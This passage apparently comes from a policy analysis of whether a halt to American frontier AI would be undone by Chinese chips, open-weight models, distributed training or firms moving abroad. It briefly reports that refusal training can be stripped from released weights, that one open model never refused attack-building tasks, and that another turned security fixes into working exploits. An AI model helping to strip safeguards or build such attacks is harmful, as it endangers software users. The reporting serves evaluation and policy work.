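Controls could also speed up Chinese chipmaking, which would matter more in a long American halt than any single training method. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, and Huawei made about half of those. Nvidia held at least 90% of that market before 2023. Chan expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and reports that Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 of its own chips.

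Chip counts overstate Huawei's progress. If Huawei makes all 750,000 chips, IFP's estimate of its 2026 output implies that each is equivalent to between a twelfth and a fifth of an Nvidia B300. Some of Huawei's earlier progress also relied on foreign manufacturing. According to congressional testimony reported by The Cipher Brief, it used shell companies to get about two million chip components from Taiwan's TSMC.

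Manufacturing is the main limit. Chinese factories can't buy the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so they have to use older machines several times on each layer. This raises costs and leaves more chips faulty. High-bandwidth memory is another limit. Chinese companies already make the HBM2 generation and planned to ship HBM3, the type in Nvidia's H100 of 2022, by 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's newest system for linking chips also has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, although it is a large improvement on what Huawei used before.

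Chan reports that Chinese factories plan to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold in one to two years. The analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei's output will halve relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027. If Huawei's output rose fivefold, Nvidia's would have to rise tenfold for that ratio to halve. Either the analysis assumes the factories will miss their target, or much of the new capacity will go to phones and other products.

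Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a target of more than 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Martijn Rasser of SCSP told The Cipher Brief that this was not credible for the most advanced chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, is testing a Chinese version of the older chip-printing machines. A Shenzhen laboratory has a prototype of the newer extreme ultraviolet machines, but commercial use is probably years away. Forecasts that put large-scale production in the early to late 2030s therefore still look reasonable.

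The controls explain only part of this effort. Anthropic points out that Beijing's main chip investment programmes began years before the controls. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term and perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking later. James Sanders of CNAS thinks China will probably build a domestic AI chip industry eventually with or without the controls, so they would mostly affect when that happens.

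If China had capable domestic chips sooner, a long American halt could delay the frontier by much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China catches up after 12 months and domestic chips then let it advance alone at 0.8 of the leader's normal pace instead of 0.5. A capability 12 months beyond the level where American companies stopped would arrive 15 months late instead of 24. That nine-month reduction is three times the delay the controls would add by lengthening China's catch-up time. But the controls would be responsible only for the part of China's improvement that would not have happened without them.

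### The size of the effect

A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is about 1.6 doublings, or about five months of progress by IFP's conversion. Better methods therefore account for a little under half of the frontier's normal yearly progress. Scarcity in China can add to this only through Chinese methods that American developers adopt.

If one in 24 of the methods that American companies adopt is Chinese, as in Llama 3, Chinese methods contribute about six days of progress a year. If the share were five in 17, the proportion of V3's methods that DeepSeek invented, they would contribute about six weeks. That is a generous upper estimate, since it assumes that American companies rely on Chinese inventions as much as DeepSeek relied on its own. The controls caused perhaps a fifth of the Chinese shortage, measured in doublings, so they would account for a fifth of those gains, or one to ten days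 a year. This calculation treats all methods as equally valuable, but they aren't, and one unusually good invention could make the true figure several times larger.

Two things lower the estimate. American companies would have found some of the methods themselves a few months later, so the gain from those methods is temporary. With more chips, Chinese developers would also have run more experiments and might have published other ideas that American companies could use. The loss of those ideas could outweigh the gains, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

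Scarcity in China most likely brings the global frontier forward by a few days a year. To bring it forward by more than six weeks a year, American companies would have to depend on Chinese methods far more than any published model shows, and only those companies know how much they do.

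## Whether open-weight models could replace a slowed closed frontier

Chinese developers publish their methods and the weights of many of their models. If every closed developer stopped work tomorrow, those weights would keep existing capabilities available, but the global frontier would advance only if open developers developed new capabilities.

### What a release leaves behind

The capabilities that open-weight models already have would almost certainly stay available. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and it can no longer monitor or ban users, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute explains. People can pass copies on, run them on private machines, and strip out the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, though they often don't need to remove it.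 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack.

The released models are also good enough for practical use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

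Having the weights doesn't guarantee being able to run them, though. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for it. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, ask for at least eight Nvidia GB300s. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

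Most people therefore have to use K3 through a company that hosts it. A government could order the hosts within its reach to stop, which would leave many people with weights they couldn't run. Small models would be much harder to suppress, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that continued through a one-year halt, people would end the year able to run models at home about as good as the best closed ones at its start.

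### How far open models trail

Whether open developers could advance the frontier depends first on how far behind they are. Most estimates measure the backward-looking gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index. CAISI used nine benchmarks it had committed to before seeing any results. AISI and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking. Mozilla fitted curves to data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

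| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average on its capabilities index | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average on its index since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
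| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM 5.3, hacking only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis's long-run index | 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On a mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show. On PortBench, where models have to rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so developers can't prepare for the exact questions. An index made largely of well-known tests will therefore tend to understate how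 far open models trail closed ones.

Open models' lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also did little to get the best out of the open models.

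The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on the 27th, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), so the lag could be 11 days longer for someone waiting to download it. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 when the model's weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. These figures show no clear trend.

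Measuring the gap by the age of the closed model that an open model matches also misses recent jumps at the frontier. yaroslavvb points out that GLM-5.2, with 51 points, equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time had 60. Mythos Preview made such a jump in hacking. On ExploitBench, in which models try to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview 57%. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

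On Mozilla's curves, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, and with a lag of 4.4 months, open models would overtake closed ones within about a year, even without a halt to closed development. That seems unlikely, because open developers would lose the benefit of copying as they drew level. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy.

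Epoch AI's estimate of four months is probably the fairest single figure for the public lag of open-weight models across many subjects, though the lag may be two to four months longer on a test that developers cannot prepare for.

### What people can do with released weights

Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on chosen examples. It takes little compute and can teach a model the contents of a company's documents or remove its refusals. It mostly changes how the model uses abilities it already has.

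Further reinforcement learning can add more, as when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5% of V3's chip-hours. Epoch AI's scores for Moonshot's K2 models give an idea of how much one generation can gain after its first release. K2 Thinking scored 145.6 in November 2025, K2.5 scored 148.2 in January and K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. This six-point gain over five and a half months is close to OpenAI's normal pace and equals three quarters of the eight-point gap between open and closed models.

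These scores are imprecise, and the confidence intervals for the first and last models overlap. Reinforcement learning also can't explain all of the improvement, since Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took over a third more training compute than K2 Thinking. Moonshot was also improving its own model with its own data, staff and training tasks, and an outsider with the same weights starts with much less. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. People can build on such a model, but they can't repeat its pre-training or change an early decision that turned out badly.

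Better use of a finished model can matter as much as more training. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours. When Lyptus let it use ten million tokens per task instead of two million, that rose to 10.5 hours. The gain equals about ten months of progress in new models at the rate Lyptus measured. The wording of instructions also helps. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu supplied.

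Closed models can make these gains too. GPT-5.3 Codex is closed, and customers of a halted company could also spend more tokens on each task or write better software around its last model. A ban on new training runs would not stop this kind of progress for open or closed models, and closed models would start from a higher level.

Past some point, progress requires pre-training a larger model from scratch, as Zhipu is attempting with its delayed GLM-5.5. Adjusting the previous model's weights cannot produce such a model, so advancing the frontier depends on who has the chips and money.

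### Training over many small sites

Developers who lack large data centres can spread a training run over many small ones. Chips in a single data centre normally exchange their adjustments to the model after every training step. Internet connections are too slow for this, so each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites average their results. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 112 H100s at a time, on three continents.

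Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² calculations, by the common rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took almost a hundred times as many, and its rough guess for GPT-5 is about 1,100 times as many. Later distributed runs have been larger, but a volunteer network would need to grow about a hundredfold from INTELLECT-1 just to repeat K2.5, which Moonshot has already surpassed.

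Reinforcement learning suits the method better, because separate sites can each generate attempts at a problem and send back only the text. A company with chips in several countries is therefore more likely to use it than a crowd of hobbyists. For example, the company could combine rented clusters that are each below the American licensing threshold, if regulators did not count them as linked. This would weaken a cap that applied to each site separately, but it would not give the company more chips.

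### Who pays for the next open model

Developers who release weights give up most of the price they could charge. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank that wants more American open-weight releases, points out in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that anyone with servers can host such a model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The institute counts this as a benefit, and it is one for users, but it means that somebody other than the developer has to cover the cost of training. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there had open weights.

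The companies that release models anyway have reasons that have little to do with leading:

- Moonshot can't serve all its customers. It paused new subscriptions less than two days after launching K3 because its chips were close to capacity, NDTV reports. A company in that position loses less by letting others host its model.
- Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1's success, which it cited as a motive, according to Epoch AI.
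- Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open model, rents out servers. Nvidia, which also releases models, sells the chips to run them. Both can profit from a model that they give away.
- Mistral, a French developer, sells to companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines, and it keeps some of its models closed.

Meta has changed its mind about open models more than once. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that they protected privacy, allowed more people to check them for dangers, and let outside developers improve Meta's work. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, though it planned to offer open versions of that generation "eventually". The leading closed companies keep even their old models closed. The Manhattan Institute thinks they do this partly because they fear distillation, and it proposes letting them cooperate on security without breaking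 antitrust law if they agree to release capable open models on a schedule.

None of these arrangements obviously pays for exploration at the frontier. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June 2026, a fifteenth of what OpenAI spent on exploration in 2024. Investors might supply the rest, since Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion in January to about $65 billion in July, even though its revenue the year before was $105 million. But that money helps only if the company can buy or rent chips with it.

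A slowdown by the leaders could make open developers less willing to release their models. Few customers will pay a high price for the second-best model, so a follower gives up little revenue by publishing it, but it would give up much more by publishing the best model in the world. Alibaba may be an early example. In July it said it planned to open the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, but by late November the larger Qwen 4 was available only through Alibaba's own service, as Ahmed reports. Xi has promised advanced models to poorer countries, and Beijing might press a company to keep releasing. Still, an open developer that caught up during a halt would lose more revenue by releasing its models than it does as a follower.

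### A one-year halt, month by month

Suppose that every closed developer stops training for 12 months while open developers continue. The table shows how far the best open model would then be from the point where the closed developers stopped, measured in months of the closed developers' normal progress. The first case uses Epoch AI's four-month lag and assumes that open developers progress as fast as the closed ones did. The other two cases add two months to the lag, because ChinaTalk thinks unreleased American models extend the public lead by that much. They also assume that open developers slow down because they have fewer new closed models to learn from.

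| Month of the halt | 4 months behind, full pace | 6 months behind, three-quarters pace | 6 months behind, half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.5 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 6 | +2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 8 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | +6 | +1.5 | −1 |
| 12 | +8 | +3 | 0 |

Progress would come in steps. Moonshot released versions of Kimi in January, April, July and November 2026, so it might release three or four during the halt. In the middle case, most of the training for the first of these would have happened before the halt. In month 6, an open model would pass the best closed model ever released to the public. The frontier would not move until after month 8, when open developers passed the models closed developers had kept in-house.

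By month 12, open-weight models would be three months past the point where the closed frontier halted. The world would then have a capability it would otherwise have had in month 3, so the halt would have caused a nine-month delay, with a leakage rate of 25%. In the first case, every new capability would arrive four months late, and the leakage rate would be 67%. In the last case, the halt would cause the full 12-month delay.

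The first case, which ignores open developers' reliance on closed models, is the least likely. The last case matches the AI Futures Project's catch-up time for China, which is expected because the best open models are mostly Chinese. If an American law imposed the halt, it would probably cover Amazon too, because a training run is the same whether or not the company publishes the result. Only the Chinese open developers would then be free to continue, under the same chip limits as before.

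If China had also agreed to halt but Amazon had not, open development would start further back. Ergo was about six months behind in December, nearly three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Counting unreleased models, Amazon would need about eight months to reach the old frontier at full pace and almost 11 at three-quarters pace, which would leave it little of the year to go further.

An open developer that got past month 8 in the middle case would have to decide whether to publish its new model. If it kept the model closed, the global frontier would advance by the same three months, but people who depended on open weights would stay near the level where the closed developers had stopped. They would improve the last public release with fine-tuning and larger token budgets.

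## Whether AI firms move, withhold products or go offshore

If a brake halted the leading AI developer, an open-weight developer would have to catch up before it could advance the frontier. The leader could avoid that delay by moving its work to another country, so relocation is the response that could, in principle, delay the frontier least. People who warn that rules drive AI away tend to confuse moving, withholding products and going offshore, which affect the frontier quite differently.

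A company that withholds a model or feature from one market has already built it and can still sell it elsewhere and use it in-house, so withholding doesn't change when anyone develops a frontier model.

A company can also move its headquarters or some of its staff. This affects the frontier only if the old location's rules were slowing development and the new location's rules are lighter. Moving also takes time.

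Placing compute abroad means training or running models in a foreign data centre, often while the staff stay at home. If a brake covered only domestic data centres, this could keep development on schedule. Without a brake, it can speed up progress at the frontier if the company gets power and chips sooner abroad.

### Products withheld from Europe

The best-documented cases of companies withholding AI products are in the European Union, where the companies have mostly blamed three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

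| Product | Where it was missing | For how long | Rule blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Italy, from 31 March 2023 | Four weeks | GDPR |
| Google's Bard | EU, from March 2023 | Nearly four months | GDPR |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, web app only | EU, from March 2024 | 71 days | None named |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | EU, from 2023 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Google's AI Overviews | EU, from 2024 | Nine months, then available in only eight countries | EU rules in general |
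| Apple Intelligence | EU, from October 2024 | About five months | DMA |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | EU, from September 2026 | Still missing in early December | DMA |

The figures for Meta AI and AI Overviews come from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, which also reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that each company complained about a different law: Apple cited the DMA, OpenAI the AI Act and Meta the GDPR.

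Italy's case differs from the others because a regulator forced OpenAI, a US company, to act. The Italian data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI cut off Italian users, then restored the service within a month, on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

The dispute over Siri AI has lasted longer. In June 2026 Apple said that European regulators had rejected every proposal it made for bringing the assistant to iPhones and iPads (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple launched it elsewhere in September. It was available in Britain but not in China (ITPro, *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*). Apple claims the DMA would make it give rival AI systems almost unlimited access to people's devices, including the ability to read and send messages and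 make purchases. *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* (iDNES.cz) also reports a reply given to Reuters, which said the decision not to launch was Apple's alone.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, says many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thinks Apple is holding Siri AI back so that frustrated customers will press the European Commission to give way, according to SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?*. Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI* found in December that Spanish users could run the assistant on a Mac but not on an iPhone. The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's, so Apple is withholding the assistant exactly where the law applies. It would do that whether it really couldn't comply or wanted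 to put pressure on the Commission.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research centre GovAI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. Across both markets, GovAI counted 68 delayed or withheld releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all to rules on training with personal data. Britain's data protection law is broadly the same as the EU's, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

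GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the study's data ended. GovAI also had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and the study has not been formally peer reviewed.

Delays had become rarer by 2026. From January to May, none of the four companies kept a publicly released model from the EU or UK. Yet Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported in October that Siri AI, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, had launched in the US but were largely unavailable in the EU. These findings probably differ partly because the first covers models and the second covers products built on them. When Anthropic kept the Claude 3 Opus app from Europeans for 71 days, European software developers could already use the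 same model through a paid API.

Losing European sales could slow a developer slightly by leaving it less money for chips. If a company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU lost all those sales and cut its research compute by a fifth, it would fall about one month behind schedule, by IFP's conversion. Delaying an assistant or a chat app there would sacrifice far less revenue.

### Threats to leave

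In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would try to comply with the AI Act but might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin that year, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If OpenAI had left, Europeans would have lost access to ChatGPT, but no research would have moved.

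California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. In August 2024, OpenAI argued that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so OpenAI's warning was never tested. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

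In September 2025 the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general examined the company's restructuring plans. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. When the state let the restructuring proceed in October, Altman said he had told the attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

In each case, the company stayed after warning that it or others might leave. That should make legislators sceptical of the next warning, but it is little evidence of how companies would respond to a severe brake. SB 53 adds perhaps 1–2% to the cost of training, which is too little to justify moving. A company forbidden to train would have a much stronger reason to leave.

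Some AI companies have moved. HeyGen, which makes video tools, went from Shenzhen to Los Angeles. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Chinese AI rules were probably not the main reason. Outside China, Manus could more easily raise American money and use American models, including Claude, on which its agent partly ran. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company, and the following month China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with its technology export rules. Beijing could still claim authority over Manus after the move because engineers had developed its technology in China.

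Relocating did not free Manus and HeyGen from American restrictions. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude, even if they operated elsewhere. Neither start-up trains frontier models, so their moves show that small software companies can leave a country but are weaker evidence of whether a developer with tens of thousands of chips could.

### Where companies put their data centres

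Frontier developers already put their data centres far from their staff. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but its first large Stargate data centre is in Abilene, Texas. xAI built its Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, while many of its engineers worked in California. A Californian limit on data centres would therefore not have covered most of the training by Californian companies.

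American AI firms are building some of their computing capacity abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a larger American-Emirati campus. The Gulf's cheap energy, land and government investors would attract American companies even if the US had no AI rules, so such projects are poor evidence that companies are fleeing regulation. The projects also need American chips, which can go there only if the US government allows it.

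American states are starting to make data centres more expensive. Virginia's legislators approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while Ohio and Utah have moved to limit the incentives they offer or attach conditions to them. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the lowest-taxed location, including overseas.

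Ohio's utilities commission also approved a tariff under which large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This gives companies a strong reason to consider other states before they sign a contract, but discourages them from leaving afterwards.

A state that paused new construction could delay a particular site more than a tax would. If the pause deprived one developer of a tenth of its planned compute, IFP's conversion implies a setback of about two weeks, lasting only until the developer opened a replacement site elsewhere. A pause in one state would probably change where data centres are built without noticeably delaying the frontier. A nationwide pause would be different, because the replacement sites would have to be abroad.

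### Copyright as a reason to train abroad

Which country's copyright law applies usually depends on where the copying happens, so developers have a reason to choose where they train. OpenAI told the British government in April 2025 that companies consider regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance when they make that choice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes this submission among its examples of industry pressure, along with OpenAI's prediction that talent will gather wherever developers train their models.

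A lawsuit in London has shown how well training a model abroad can protect a developer from copyright claims. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes image generators, over its use of Getty's photographs. In 2025 Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had done the training in Britain. American law has been more favorable to developers in at least one important case, Bartz v. Anthropic, in which the court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use.

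The EU has tried to stop developers from avoiding its copyright rules by training models outside the EU. Its copyright directive lets developers mine text and data under certain exceptions, and the AI Act requires anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting EU copyright. Developers can still train elsewhere, but the Act's preamble says this requirement should apply wherever the training took place.

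Complying with the EU's code of practice may not take much time. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how developers of a model for European languages tried to follow it. They filtered out blacklisted websites, removed duplicate documents, and limited how often the model saw each document during training to make it less likely to reproduce one word for word. None of these steps would delay a large developer by months. Losing a large share of its training data might, but training abroad would not avoid that loss if the developer wanted to sell in Europe.

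### Which rules a company can escape

The copyright cases suggest that a rule is more likely to push activity offshore if it applies only to work done in a particular place, because a company can escape it by moving the work. If a rule is instead a condition of access to a market, it applies wherever the company has its offices and computers, and the company can avoid it only by giving up that market.

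| Rule | What triggers it | Would moving staff or compute escape it? | Would withholding the product escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting a model on the EU market | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model, if California has authority over the company | Not while it does business there | Only partly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Not while people use the model there | Yes, for a company that develops elsewhere |
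| British copyright limits on training | Copying works in Britain | Yes | No |
| Virginia's data-centre tax | Using electricity in Virginia | Yes | No |
| US export controls | American chips and technology | Mostly no | No |

AI systems offered or used in the EU may fall under its rules even if their developers are based elsewhere, according to *EADC* (2026), a test of how well language models comply with EU and Chinese law. So OpenAI could not have escaped the AI Act in 2023 just by closing all its European offices. It would also have had to cut off its European customers.

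California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a developer by the compute used to train its models and doesn't require it to be based in California. A company that moved to Texas would still have customers in California, so the state could reasonably claim authority over it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and doesn't depend on headquarters either, which matters more there because the largest developers are based on the West Coast.

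Companies cannot easily escape these laws by moving, but the laws do little to slow the global frontier. The AI Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, so a company that withholds a model from Europe can keep developing it. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but this reporting does not slow development.

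A market-access rule could restrain development if it made access depend on how a company behaved worldwide. The EU could, for example, bar any developer that had trained a model above a certain size that year. Companies would comply only if the European market were worth more to them than the forbidden training. Few frontier developers would give up that training to keep a fifth of their revenue, particularly with a rival close behind.

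The US government has stronger means of controlling American developers. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the US order taking Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market applied worldwide. Anthropic could not have complied by withdrawing only from the American market. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

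Regulating cloud companies is another way to keep a rule in force when AI work moves abroad. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that data centre owners keep records of large customers, verify what they do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. The proposal focuses more on who owns a data centre than on where it is, so an American law of this kind could cover an American cloud company's data centres in Malaysia as well as those in Virginia. Heim and colleagues still think many countries need to adopt the scheme, because otherwise AI work will move to places with weaker oversight. Work that can run in foreign-owned data centres is the most likely to move, though their owners also tend to depend on American chips.

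### The Brussels effect

A market's rules sometimes change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the way EU rules spread. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two forms. In the de facto form, companies sell one EU-compliant version everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining two. In the de jure form, other governments copy the rules. The GDPR spread in both ways.

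The de facto form requires a market too large to abandon and rules stricter than those elsewhere, or there would be nothing to spread. Companies must be able to follow the rules, and customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product worse or more expensive. Keeping separate versions must also be expensive. It is most expensive when a company has to make the change early in development and then maintain two lines of work.

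This last condition helps sort AI rules. A rule about pre-training or training data is expensive to follow for Europe alone, because a company would have to train a second model. A rule about a phone's features is much cheaper to confine to one region. Siegmann and Anderljung expected much of the DMA not to spread for this kind of reason. Four years later, Apple launched Siri AI everywhere except on European phones and in a few other places. They thought the AI Act would spread in part, mainly for products it classes as high-risk, such as medical devices. High-risk products made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

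In April 2023, while ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, OpenAI gave users around the world a way to turn off their chat history and keep those conversations out of training. The timing suggests that European pressure played a part, and such a setting is simpler to offer to everyone than only to Europeans.

Few other places have a large enough market to do the same. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, say Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, so if it adopted strict rules alone, companies could find it easier to withhold their products than to rebuild them. Governments also copy each other's rules only in part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and the EU's law agree in outline but differ on definitions and scope, so a developer that satisfies one may still have to do extra work for another.

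The Brussels effect, where it operates, is the reverse of displacement, because a rule in one place slows or changes work in others. It could reach Chinese as well as American developers if they wanted European customers. But the rules that have spread so far concern privacy, documentation and testing, which change how a company behaves at release more than how fast it trains. A rule that stopped training would meet the cost condition, since a company can't halt training for Europe alone, but not the market condition, since the company would leave the European market rather than comply.

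### The industry's warning and its critics

In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. It argued that even modest requirements could harm national security by slowing American progress. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Many of them may not do so, and most start-ups are not building frontier models.

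In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes such claims and argues that the supposed refuge in China is largely a myth. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. To explain Europe's weakness in technology, he cites Bradford, who blames shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets more than digital regulation. If she is right, a company that left Europe would do so mostly for funding and staff.

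Abiri also argues that good rules can attract companies and speed them up. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox". Firms in the sandbox reached the market 40% faster than through the standard process, and those that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. American regulators' median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included fixed timetables.

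These examples are weaker than Abiri suggests. Firms that pass a selective test are likely to be better than those that don't, so not all of the extra investment can be credited to the sandbox. Faster drug reviews show that an existing regulator can improve, but not that drugs reach patients sooner than they would without one. Abiri presents one survey as early evidence from AI regulation, but it was a survey of institutional investors about digital assets. He also grants that badly designed rules cause harm. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

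The more important limit of Abiri's argument here is that it doesn't apply to brakes. He answers the arbitrage warning by saying that good regulation need not slow companies down, and a rule that doesn't slow them gives them no reason to move. But a brake is meant to slow companies, so his reassurance that sandboxes and clear deadlines speed things up doesn't help someone who wants the frontier to arrive later. OpenAI makes the opposite mistake in its warning by treating modest compliance costs as though they were a ban on training, which the record of threats since 2023 doesn't support.

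### If a country banned training at home

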